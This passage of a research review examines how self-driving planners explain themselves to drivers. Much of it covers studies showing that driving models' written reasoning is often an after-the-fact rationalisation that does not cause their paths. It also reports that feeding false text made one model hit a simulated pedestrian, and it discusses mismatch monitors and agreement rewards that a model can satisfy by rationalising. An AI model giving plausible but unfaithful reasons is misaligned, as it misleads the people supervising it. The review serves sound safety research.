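During road tests, a screen showed the concepts as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path. Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the final layer receives only the concept values. This guarantees that the planner can't rank one path above another unless their concept values differ.

However, the screen shows values only for the chosen path, and the choice depends on how the paths compare. Suppose the final layer doubles the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and adds the value for "close to another vehicle" (the numbers are invented):

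| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Carry on | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The car stops, and the driver sees "close to another vehicle, 90%" and "approaching stopped vehicle, 70%". The 90% figure is the same for the chosen path and the runner-up, so it made no difference to the choice, but the driver would naturally take it as the reason because it is higher. Showing how each concept differed between the two paths would avoid this mistake, although the display would be harder to read.

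The values also may not match their names well. In the 2024 version, the classifier found an average of 77% of the scenes to which a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive answers were correct. Low precision is common when a concept is rare, but a driver would still see the false alarms.

A planner can drive as well as before with such unreliable concepts, possibly because the concept values carry more information than their names suggest. The final layer receives exact numbers, and a difference between 0.31 and 0.34 might reflect something about the path that has no name on the list. The concept values would then still cause the decision, but the words on the screen would describe only part of what they contain. Engineers could test this by giving the final layer only a yes or no for each concept and checking whether the driving gets worse.

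### Three wrong guesses on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver, whose job is to supervise test cars, sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher also on board. In three situations, the driver had a mistaken idea of why the car was stopping:

| What the car did | What the driver assumed | What the screen showed | What happened next |
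|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped repeatedly just before a pick-up and drop-off zone | It was stopping for the zone | "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved it away from some parked cars, and it set off again |
| Braked next to a traffic cone | It was braking for the cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle", though there was none | The team removed the cone, and the car braked in the same place |
| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner was responding to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist", below 1% | The driver began switching on the automation at lower speeds |

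The cone test gives the best evidence about causes. Without the cone, the car's speed and the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" followed almost the same course as before, so the cone can't have been the reason. The test doesn't fully establish the other explanation, because everything else at that spot also stayed the same. A more direct test would hold down the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" while the car drives the same stretch, and check whether the car still brakes.

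The screen also doesn't show why the planner's numbers resembled those for a stopped vehicle, a limit Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. But a supervising driver may not need to know why. On an empty road, "approaching stopped vehicle" is enough to show that the braking is a mistake, just as "obstacle ahead" would be when the car brakes for a shadow.

The evidence from the pick-up zone is weaker. That test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original final layer instead of feeding into the decision. The value for "close to another vehicle" rose and fell with the car's stopping and starting, but it didn't cause either. Moving the car also changed its position relative to both the zone and the parked cars.

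After the cyclist test, Kenny and colleagues found that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. The car stopped only because a rule-based backup system overrode the planner. From outside, the car appeared to handle cyclists well, so a driver without the display would have had good reason to trust it.

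The driver was right to be more careful, but the low percentage alone didn't reveal the flaw. It could have meant that the planner was not responding to the cyclist or that the classifier was bad at recognising scenes with cyclists, and both were true. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was zero for "close to cyclist" on test data. The team needed a separate analysis to work out what had stopped the car.

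The cyclist test also shows that an explanation can be faithful to the planner without explaining what the car does. In Motional's account of the work, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". That isn't true of the cyclist test, which the same article describes, because the backup system braked the car. A light that came on whenever the backup system took over would have corrected the driver's mistake more directly.

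The track tests don't show how often the driver predicted the car's behaviour correctly with and without the display. The lower speeds around the cyclist are a real change. But the driver repeated the test several times with a researcher in the car, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the display.

### Did people predict the car's behaviour better?

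To test the findings with more people, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study in which 120 participants followed the events of the three track situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic explanation meant to require about the same mental effort. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference (Cohen's *d* of 1.58).

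This measures whether people gave up a wrong belief, not whether they could predict what the car would do next. The explanations were also likely to make some difference, because someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle has another explanation for why it braked besides the cone. A false explanation that sounded equally specific might have worked just as well. To show that faithfulness matters, the study would have needed a third group given plausible but wrong concepts.

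The published version tested people's predictions directly. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study with 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and a separate one that analysed data from 99 participants. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and the researchers reported that concepts improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

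Speed and steering show what the car is doing, while concepts suggest why, so comparing them is close to comparing state with reasons in the transparency model of Chen and colleagues. A baseline with no information would have been much easier to beat. This comparison is the best evidence so far that reasons taken from a planner help people anticipate what a car will do.

The study of 99 online participants does not yet provide evidence about how people supervise an automated car. A person was driving when the team recorded the public-road scenes, and the participants did not have to watch a road or decide whether to brake. According to The Rundown, the researchers report on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that an interface for ordinary cars must avoid distraction. Nobody has established whether the method reduces crashes.

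### What the list leaves out

CW-Net can only use concepts that someone put on the list. If a car slows down because its map gives the wrong speed limit, and the list has no concept for speed limits, what the driver sees depends on which function calculates the percentages. Kenny and colleagues mention two standard ones. With a sigmoid, each concept gets its own percentage, so all of them can be low, and a careful driver might conclude that the reason isn't on the list. With a softmax, the percentages always add up to 100. If there were only three concepts and their raw values were 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the screen would show 37%, 33% and 30%, and the driver would see a leading reason even though no concept had much support.

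A longer list of concepts would cover more situations, but each concept needs labelled examples and gives the driver more to read. The rare situations that most need explaining have the fewest examples. The concepts are also general, so on a street with parked cars on both sides, "close to another vehicle" doesn't show which vehicle matters. An earlier method from members of the same team compared the current scene with particular past examples, and Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

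They also say their method works with any trained network. So far they have demonstrated it with one planner, which received detected objects and scored a set of candidate paths. The simplest end-to-end networks may have no scoring step to replace.

Finally, the concepts describe the scene but not the car's goals. "Close to cyclist" could accompany a path that gives the cyclist plenty of room or one that squeezes past. To judge the manoeuvre, the driver would also want to know how the planner weighed the cyclist's safety against saving time.

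### A planner that scores human reasons

Suryana's 2026 dissertation makes that weighing explicit by describing a way to choose between paths according to the reasons of the people affected, as the tracking condition requires. Its main example comes from a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal.

In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), only one of the experts interviewed explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several expected the driver to take control and overtake. If they are right, a car that strictly obeys the rule may leave the decision to an impatient driver.

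Suryana simulates a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road, with a limit of 30 km/h and no oncoming traffic. The simulation includes three "agents", each with one reason. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. At every moment, each agent gives the car a score between 0 and 1:

| Agent | Score is 1 while | Otherwise the score is |
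|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the road | *e*^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is how many metres it is over the centre line |
| Driver | The car has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is that time in seconds |
| Cyclist (safety) | The car is more than 8 metres away | *e*^(−0.2(8 − *d*)), where *d* is the distance in metres |
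| Cyclist (comfort) | The car has spent less than 5 seconds within 8 metres | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 5)), where *t* is that time in seconds |

The cyclist's score is the product of safety and comfort. The driver's and the cyclist's time penalties apply only while the car is still within the distance shown.

In one simulation, these scores determined when the planner searched for a new path. Without them, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the planner used the scores, the car followed the cyclist until 11.5 seconds, when the driver's score had fallen below a threshold of 0.7. The planner normally penalizes the oncoming lane much like an obstacle, but it then reduced that penalty, found a path around the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds.

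A second simulation uses the scores to compare several candidate paths. The software averages each agent's score over the whole path, multiplies it by that agent's weight (the weights add up to 1) and adds the results. It then multiplies the sum by a balance factor, which is lower when the weights are unequal. The software selects the path with the highest result.

Two invented paths, each lasting 20 seconds, show how this works. On the first, the car stays 6 metres behind the cyclist. On the second, it overtakes at once, spending 4 seconds at 3 metres from the cyclist and 1 metre over the centre line. With equal weights, the balance factor is 1 and the totals are:

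| | Follow | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Driver | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Cyclist | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The driver is content for the first 10 seconds of following, but the driver's score then falls to 0.14 by the end, averaging 0.72. The cyclist also scores badly because the car is too close the whole time. Overtaking breaks the rule for only 4 seconds out of 20, so it lowers the policymaker's score very little. If the driver and the cyclist shared the remaining weight equally, following would have the better overall score only if the policymaker had more than 92% of the weight.

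### Why the narrowest gap won

Suryana compared four paths: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

The formulas help explain the ranking. Suppose the car passes 1 metre from the cyclist while it is 1 metre over the centre line. Moving another metre away from the cyclist raises the cyclist's safety score from 0.25 to 0.30 but lowers the policymaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67, a drop almost three times as large as the cyclist's gain. Most of the cyclist's penalty builds up as the gap narrows from 8 metres to 2, so the last metre barely affects the score, although it matters most to a real cyclist. A steeper curve at short distances could reverse the ranking without changing whose reasons count or how much.

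Suryana stresses that the method doesn't endorse breaking traffic rules, and that it assumes the formulas represent people's reasons correctly. A police officer, for example, might treat crossing the line as simply illegal, not as 18% worse for each metre. In the simulations, a small change in the weights sometimes caused an abrupt switch to a different path, and Suryana leaves open who should set the weights.

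The balance factor offers less protection than its name suggests. Suryana introduces it so that no agent's reasons are left out. The factor is

*B* = (1 − *D*/*N*) × *m*

where *D* measures how far the weights are from the ideal ones, *N* adjusts for the size of the ideal weights, and *m* is the smallest ratio between an agent's weight and its ideal weight. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, *B* is about 0.40. (Suryana reports 0.487, which is the result without dividing by *N*.)

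But *B* depends only on the weights, which are the same for every path, so multiplying all the totals by 0.40 can't change which is highest. *B* matters only when someone compares different sets of weights, or gives an agent a weight of zero, which makes every total zero and leaves no winner. If the cyclist's weight is reasonable, *B* doesn't prevent the car from choosing a path that is terrible for the cyclist. A minimum score for each agent would address this more directly. Suryana uses such thresholds to trigger a search for a new path, but the scores still drop temporarily during the overtaking manoeuvre.

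### Would these scores help a driver?

No driver has yet seen the scores in a published test. Suryana evaluated the method only in computer simulations. In the steering experiment that Suryana ran with George and colleagues, drivers felt the car's plan through the wheel but did not receive the scores. Suryana suggests that future studies examine how people interpret the car's actions and whether they feel that the car tracks their reasons.

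If the planner uses the scores to choose its path, they faithfully explain that choice. They wouldn't explain why the planner generated those four paths, since it generates candidates using separate criteria for length, smoothness, obstacles and traffic rules. A driver who wonders why the car didn't wait for a wider stretch of road might find that this option was never among the candidates.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, also propose using the scores to evaluate other planners, including end-to-end ones. A regulator could then assess a car's planned paths without access to the carmaker's source code. The scores could be a useful test of the car's behaviour, but they would no longer explain it, because they would have played no part in the decision. The researchers also suggest working backwards from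 a chosen path to the weights that could have produced it. In the two-path example, the car overtakes whenever the policymaker's weight is below 92% and the others share the rest equally, so seeing it overtake reveals very little about its priorities.

A supervising driver would probably find three scores that change from moment to moment too much to read. A short message such as "overtaking to save time" might be enough, and the driver could disagree with it. In the formulas, the driver is always impatient after 10 seconds, but the person at the wheel may be happy to wait. That person could cancel the manoeuvre or, if the carmaker allowed it, change the weight. The car would then respond to that driver's own reasons rather than only to those of an average driver.

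Like a display of uncertainty, the scores would be least helpful when the car fails to detect someone. If the software misses a cyclist and treats the road as empty, the cyclist's score stays at 1, and the display would indicate that the car is treating them perfectly even when it is about to hit them.

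## When a driving model reasons in words, do the words explain the driving?

Vision-language-action models produce text as well as a driving path. They can write sentences such as "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing," which are easier for a driver to read than three changing scores. Many of these models write the text before they plan the path, so the text looks like the reasoning that led to the path. Researchers have begun to test whether it is, and the results differ from model to model.

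### How a model produces text and a path

Several recent tests use Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from Nvidia. It works in roughly three steps:

1. It takes in images from four cameras and a record of the car's own recent motion.
2. A language model writes a sentence with a manoeuvre and a reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk".
3. A path generator produces the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds, using the sentence, the images and the motion record.

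The path generator could ignore the sentence, because it also has the images and the motion record. (The Concept-Wrapper Network rules out this kind of bypass, since its final layer receives only the concept values.)

Training can even produce a model whose words don't affect its driving. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) points out that a recording of an expert driver contains one decision for each scene, and that the scene determines the decision. A planner can therefore learn to copy the expert from the scene alone. Its text and path will then usually agree because both depend on the same images, but changing the text wouldn't change the path.

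In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues distinguished explanations tied to a car's controller from rationalisations made up after the fact. Today's models write their reasoning before planning a path, but the text can still be a rationalisation if the path doesn't depend on it.

### Changing the words, then the scene

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by editing the text and checking whether the path changes. They can also remove the object that the text cites and check whether both the text and the path change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses both tests.

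An example with invented numbers shows how they work. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing, and the model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing". The tester keeps the images the same, replaces the sentence, and has the model plan the path again. For comparison, the tester also blanks the cameras. The table shows how far ahead each path puts the car, in metres:

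| Condition | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Average difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | – |
| Same meaning in other words | 9 | 16 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| "Keep speed, the crossing is clear" | 9.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 2.1 |
| Cameras blanked | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 7.5 |

The path shifts by 2.1 metres when the meaning of the text changes and by 0.2 metres when the meaning stays the same. The tester takes the difference, 1.9 metres, as the effect of the changed meaning, which is about 25% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The text therefore has some influence. But the car still slows to less than half its speed when the text is changed to an instruction to carry on, so most of the slowing must have another cause.

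Next, the tester erases the pedestrian from the images and lets the model write a new sentence and plan a new path. There are four possible results:

| | New path keeps its speed | New path still slows |
|---|---|---|
| **New text drops the pedestrian** | Text and path both depended on the pedestrian | The text cited the pedestrian, but the car would have slowed anyway |
| **New text still cites the pedestrian** | The path depended on the pedestrian, but the text doesn't match the scene | Neither depended on seeing the pedestrian |

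Removing the pedestrian that the model cites as its reason shows whether the pedestrian affected the driving. Even if the model's words and driving both change, the images may have changed each of them separately. Editing the text shows whether the words affected the driving.

### Four models and five edits

Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo-R1 and a model called AutoVLA on 349 recorded driving events. They tested a fourth model, ORION, on a separate set of 799 scenes. The table gives the average change in the path after subtracting the effect of rewording, as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras:

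| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Text replaced with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision replaced with one from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

Deleting the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its meaning did, so their paths can't depend much on what the text means. All three changes of meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5's path, but deleting the text moved the path no more than rewording the text did. A wrong sentence can change this model's path, but the model seems to plan much the same path without any text.

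Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. The percentages are a rough guide, because they don't account for how large a change the new text called for. If an edit turns "nudge right" into "nudge left", even a model that followed the text perfectly might move the path by only a metre or two. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and its end by 2.1 metres. The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as a response.

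The researchers also checked unedited outputs, comparing the direction in the text (left or right) with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 cases. The match rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) were no better than chance.

Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the path's endpoint, so the Alpamayo figures may include some nudges on bends that were wrongly counted as contradictions. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5's text described a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The lane curved right, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved left as described, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

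AutoVLA's result is harder to explain away. Its text matches its path about nine times in ten, yet changing the meaning of the text hardly changes the path. A driver who watched this car for a month would find its explanations usually accurate and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they caused its actions.

In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the model's text had cited, and the new text never cited them. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same. They don't report how often this happened.

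### Better driving without better reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared versions of an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene.

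After the extra training, the path was often closer to a human driver's even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so at least some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the model. However, the car's position across the lane improved most reliably when the text also improved.

This finding is compatible with the October results from Manalu and colleagues. They found that Alpamayo-1.5, which had reinforcement learning, responded much more consistently to changes of meaning than the Alpamayo-R1 weights they tested, which had none. Training can give the text more influence over the path and also improve the path in ways unrelated to the text. Reinforcement learning also may not account for the whole difference between the models. Manalu and colleagues describe them as differing only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*,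 report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

The two teams also got different results when they changed the scene. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add dangers such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text responded appropriately in only 17% of cases and its path in 15%. Both did so, for the same reason, in about 5%. In the October study, the text reflected the change every time an object was removed.

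The likely explanation is that Manalu and colleagues removed objects the models had already mentioned in their text, whereas a model has to detect a new hazard before it can describe it. The generated images were also unlike anything in the models' training data. Still, a driver supervises in order to handle unusual hazards, and the text was least reliable in scenes that contained them.

### Can a sentence make the car brake?

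Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty simulated road. They repeatedly replaced its reasoning text with a sentence about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20 metres less than it did without the false text. They also placed a pedestrian near the kerb and fed in a false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model used its own text. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

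ORION did not respond to meaning in the same way. One of its texts shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43. Repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found that the text had much less influence in Alpamayo-1.5. Using 120 recorded drives, they removed or replaced one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved forwards or backwards. Swapping the text had the smallest effect. Removing the record of the car's own motion had the largest, roughly ten times that of blanking the cameras. The model mostly planned to continue at its current speed.

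When a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead was turned from lengthwise to sideways in a simulation, the share of reasoning texts calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres. Most plans already braked almost to a stop at that distance, so a new text could make little difference. More worryingly, 58.1% of the sampled paths in the hazard scenes ran into the obstacle, although a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the network's internal state.

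The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. In the Uber experiment, a false sentence shortened the planned path over the next two seconds by only about 0.4 metres. The difference grew to 20 metres because the sentence was present at every step. Each small reduction in speed probably also entered the motion record, which the model follows closely. If so, a correct warning that appears only at the last moment would have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues add that the simulator's images differ from the real ones Alpamayo learned from, which probably made it rely more on text than it would on a real road.

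### Rewarding agreement

One remedy is to reward a model during training when its words match its path. According to Yu and colleagues, Nvidia's training method for Alpamayo-R1 includes such a reward. Software can label both the text and the path with manoeuvres from a shared list, such as "slow down" or "move left", and check whether the labels match.

Rewarding a model for text that matches its driving should make contradictions less common, but it can't rule them out in any given case. It also doesn't ensure that the text causes the driving, because a model can earn the full reward by rationalising the path it was going to take anyway.

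Checking whether a model's words match its path is also difficult. Yu and colleagues built a rule-based check modelled on Nvidia's procedure, though their version may differ from it. Among 100 outputs, their check caught only 9 of 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. A reward with that error rate would often encourage the wrong outputs.

Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check more of the chain from scene to path. It checks whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. When they used the results as a training reward, 61.4% of outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only an accurate path, though the paths became slightly less accurate.

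Google's Gemini model labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also judged the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases. Pinocchio's text and path responded together in 7.6% of the 66 scenes with added hazards, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about five scenes to three. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

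### Decisions that bind the planner

Commit2Drive, published in November 2026, makes the planner follow a decision stated in words. The model picks one of four decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) and adds a number, either a stopping distance or a target speed. One possible decision is to slow to 4 metres per second. A lookup table turns the decision into a code for the planner.

To stop the planner from ignoring the code, Zhang and colleagues changed the training data. For each recorded scene, they worked out which of the four decisions would be safe and legal. They used the expert's path as the example for the expert's decision and created a path for each alternative by changing the speed along the same route. Each scene then has several correct paths, and only the decision determines which one the planner should produce.

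On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's planned path contradicted its stated decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed the new decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Commit2Drive therefore passes the text-editing test, at least for speed.

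Zhang and colleagues describe the link between the model's words and its driving as learned but not guaranteed. However, a fixed rule can be used to infer the driving decision from any planned path, so a car could detect the remaining contradictions between words and path as they occur.

However, drivers see the car's motion rather than its plan, and the stated decision matches the motion much less well. The car's motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, largely because the model makes a new plan at every step, and the new plan may differ from the last. A driver who reads "slow" could therefore see the car speed up a moment later. To be useful on a display, a decision would have to hold for a few seconds.

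The binding decision also does not include a reason. The model receives facts such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego" before it decides, but the link to the planner covers only the decision and its number. If a display showed "slowing for the red light", the car would be bound to slow down, but nothing would establish that the light was the cause. In terms of the three levels of transparency, Commit2Drive makes the car's planned action more dependable but leaves its reasons as uncertain as before.

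When a model's driving closely follows its text, mistakes in the text carry over into the driving, as the Uber trials with the pedestrian showed. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because ignoring the text protects the driving from those mistakes but means the text can't explain it.

### Checking for a mismatch during the drive

A car could also compare the text with the path while driving and raise an alarm when they don't match. Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 to see how well this would work. In 50 of them, the text misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or didn't make sense. In 26 of the other 100, the path didn't follow the manoeuvre in the text, which left 74 outputs, about half, with both a sound text and a matching path. The researchers chose varied scenes, so that share may be higher in ordinary driving. Nvidia has released a successor,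 Alpamayo 2 Super, which may do better.

Mismatches were a useful danger sign. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

The most accurate checker gave a large language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, with 4 false alarms. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, but one accurate version of the checker took 3.75 seconds per plan. A version that took a tenth of a second raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching outputs. Requiring two alarms in a row removed most of another version's false alarms but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%.

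An alarm doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong, and the right response depends on which it is. If the text describes stopping for a pedestrian but the path continues, the car should probably brake. But if the text describes overtaking into oncoming traffic and the path stays in its lane, the path is right. The check also misses cases where the text and path share a mistake, and it can't detect a rationalisation, because a rationalisation matches the path. Yu and colleagues ran the checks on recorded outputs, so they don't know whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

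In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, while the model is still writing. Their monitor estimates from the first few words whether the finished text will be correct and, if it probably won't be, steers the model towards better words. This raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell by 30.4%.

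In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 was about to turn left and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text about stopping for the yellow left-turn arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. This kind of correction helps only if changing the text changes the planned path. With a model that controls a robot arm, the same method made the text far more accurate but hardly changed how often the robot succeeded. The method is also slow. Each planning step took about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels 32 metres in that time.

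### A false reason may be worse than silence

Suppose a Level 2 car displays "Stopping for the vehicle ahead" while its planned path runs into that vehicle. A driver who sees the vehicle and reads the message has good reason to wait for the car to brake. On the Swedish test track, drivers who expected the car to act steered too late even without a message. A message would have strengthened that expectation. Without one, a driver would at least judge by the car's movement.

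A false reason can also do harm when the car drives well. Suppose the car slows near a cyclist and displays "slowing for the cyclist", but would have slowed there even without the cyclist. The driver looks up, sees the cyclist and concludes that the car slows for cyclists. Looking at the road exposes the error when the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, but here it seems to confirm the message because the cyclist is real. The driver will discover the error only when the car fails to slow for a cyclist.

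People react to wrong explanations that they can recognise. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car. The driving in each scene stayed the same, but the explanation was either correct, stated the right action but gave the wrong reason, or got both wrong. A wrong reason alone lowered people's confidence in the car's driving from 5.16 to 3.68 out of 10. The share of ratings in which they preferred relying on the car to driving themselves fell from 36.5% to 24.3%.

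But viewers could see the errors in those videos, such as a pedestrian being called a cyclist. A rationalisation can describe the scene perfectly, so viewers would have had no reason to rate it lower. Every video also had an explanation, so the experiment couldn't compare a false reason with no explanation, and nobody had to take over driving. Taylor and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when a robot's information was unreliable, but their experiment also lacked a condition in which the robot gave no information.

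No user study appears to have tested whether a plausible false reason misleads a supervising driver more than silence does. Such a study would need people supervising a car that fails without warning, as in the Swedish experiment. One group would read a true account of what the car was responding to, another would read a fluent false one, and a third would read nothing. The researchers would then count how many in each group braked in time.

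## What do cars on sale show their drivers, and what do the rules require?

Drivers need to know whether a car is steering before they can judge its reasons for acting. Cars mostly use symbols to show this. In *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs*, Liu, Figalová and Bengler (2022) tested how well people understand these symbols, using pictures of the displays in a BMW 3 Series, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volkswagen Passat.

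### Three displays and five questions

Volkswagen kept the traditional dials and showed the automation's state in small icons at the bottom. Tesla had no dials, and its touchscreen beside the driver showed the car and the surrounding vehicles in detail. BMW combined the two approaches.

Participants had to answer five questions about each picture. The table gives the number of icons on each display that could help with the answer:

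| Question | BMW | Tesla | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system controlling the speed? | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Is the system steering? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Has it detected a vehicle ahead? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Has it detected the lane markings? | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Can you switch on speed control and steering together? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Extra icons helped in some cases. More people found a useful icon for speed control on the BMW and Volkswagen displays than on Tesla's. But the extra icons also caused mistakes. Some people took Volkswagen's icon for "lane assist", which steers only when the car is about to cross a line, to mean that the car was steering all the time. Another Volkswagen icon showed a small car whether or not the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and some people cited it as evidence that the system had detected one.

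All five questions are about the car's state. None covers the car's next action, the reason for it, or the system's confidence in it, so a display could get full marks without explaining anything the car does. The results also can't be applied to Tesla's current cars, because the company has since replaced the driving software.

### Scoring understanding

Each of the 33 participants saw ten pictures, chosen at random from 11 situations for each brand. They first clicked "Yes, I understand" or "No, I do not understand" as fast as they could, then answered the five questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Anyone who clicked "No" scored zero for that picture. For the others, the score was

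*T* = *A*(1 − *t*/*t*ₘₐₓ)

where *A* is the share of correct answers, *t* is the time before the click, and *t*ₘₐₓ is the longest time anyone took. If the slowest person took 20 seconds, someone who clicked after 6 seconds and got four answers right would score 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The time discount makes sense because drivers can't study a display for long, but it can give a higher score to someone who understood less. With a 20-second maximum, someone who clicks after 2 seconds and gets three of five answers right scores 0.54, while someone who takes 10 seconds and gets all five right scores 0.50. If the faster person's two mistakes are about whether the car is steering and controlling its speed, that person is the more dangerous driver. The score also depends on the slowest participant, so results from different groups aren't directly comparable.

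Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three brands. People who already used driving assistance scored 0.12 higher than novices (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.22). This suggests people learn what the icons mean through use, though those who understand such displays easily may also be more inclined to use the systems.

Participants also rated how easy each display was to understand. These ratings correlated at only 0.25 with the measured scores, so people often felt they understood a display when they didn't, or the reverse. This is a problem for methods like the one in *Automated Driving System HMIs*, which uses a questionnaire to measure whether an interface gives clear information about the system's state and what the user should do. A questionnaire can quickly identify displays that people dislike or find confusing, but it can't show whether they have misread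 one.

Liu's doctoral thesis, *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* (2024), continued the work in a driving simulator with three new displays based on the first results. In one experiment, some of the 12 participants thought the automation was on when it was only on standby, the same mistake that preceded Kyle Shanahan's crash. Nobody was steering, and the car strayed far from the centre of its lane.

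Liu also looked for a way to measure effort during a drive without interrupting the driver. Heart rate variability and skin conductance differed between the displays and indicated the least effort with the clearest one, while brain activity did not differ reliably. However, low effort does not show that a driver understands what the car is doing. A driver who is sure the car is steering may be very relaxed, and would produce the same readings if that belief were wrong.

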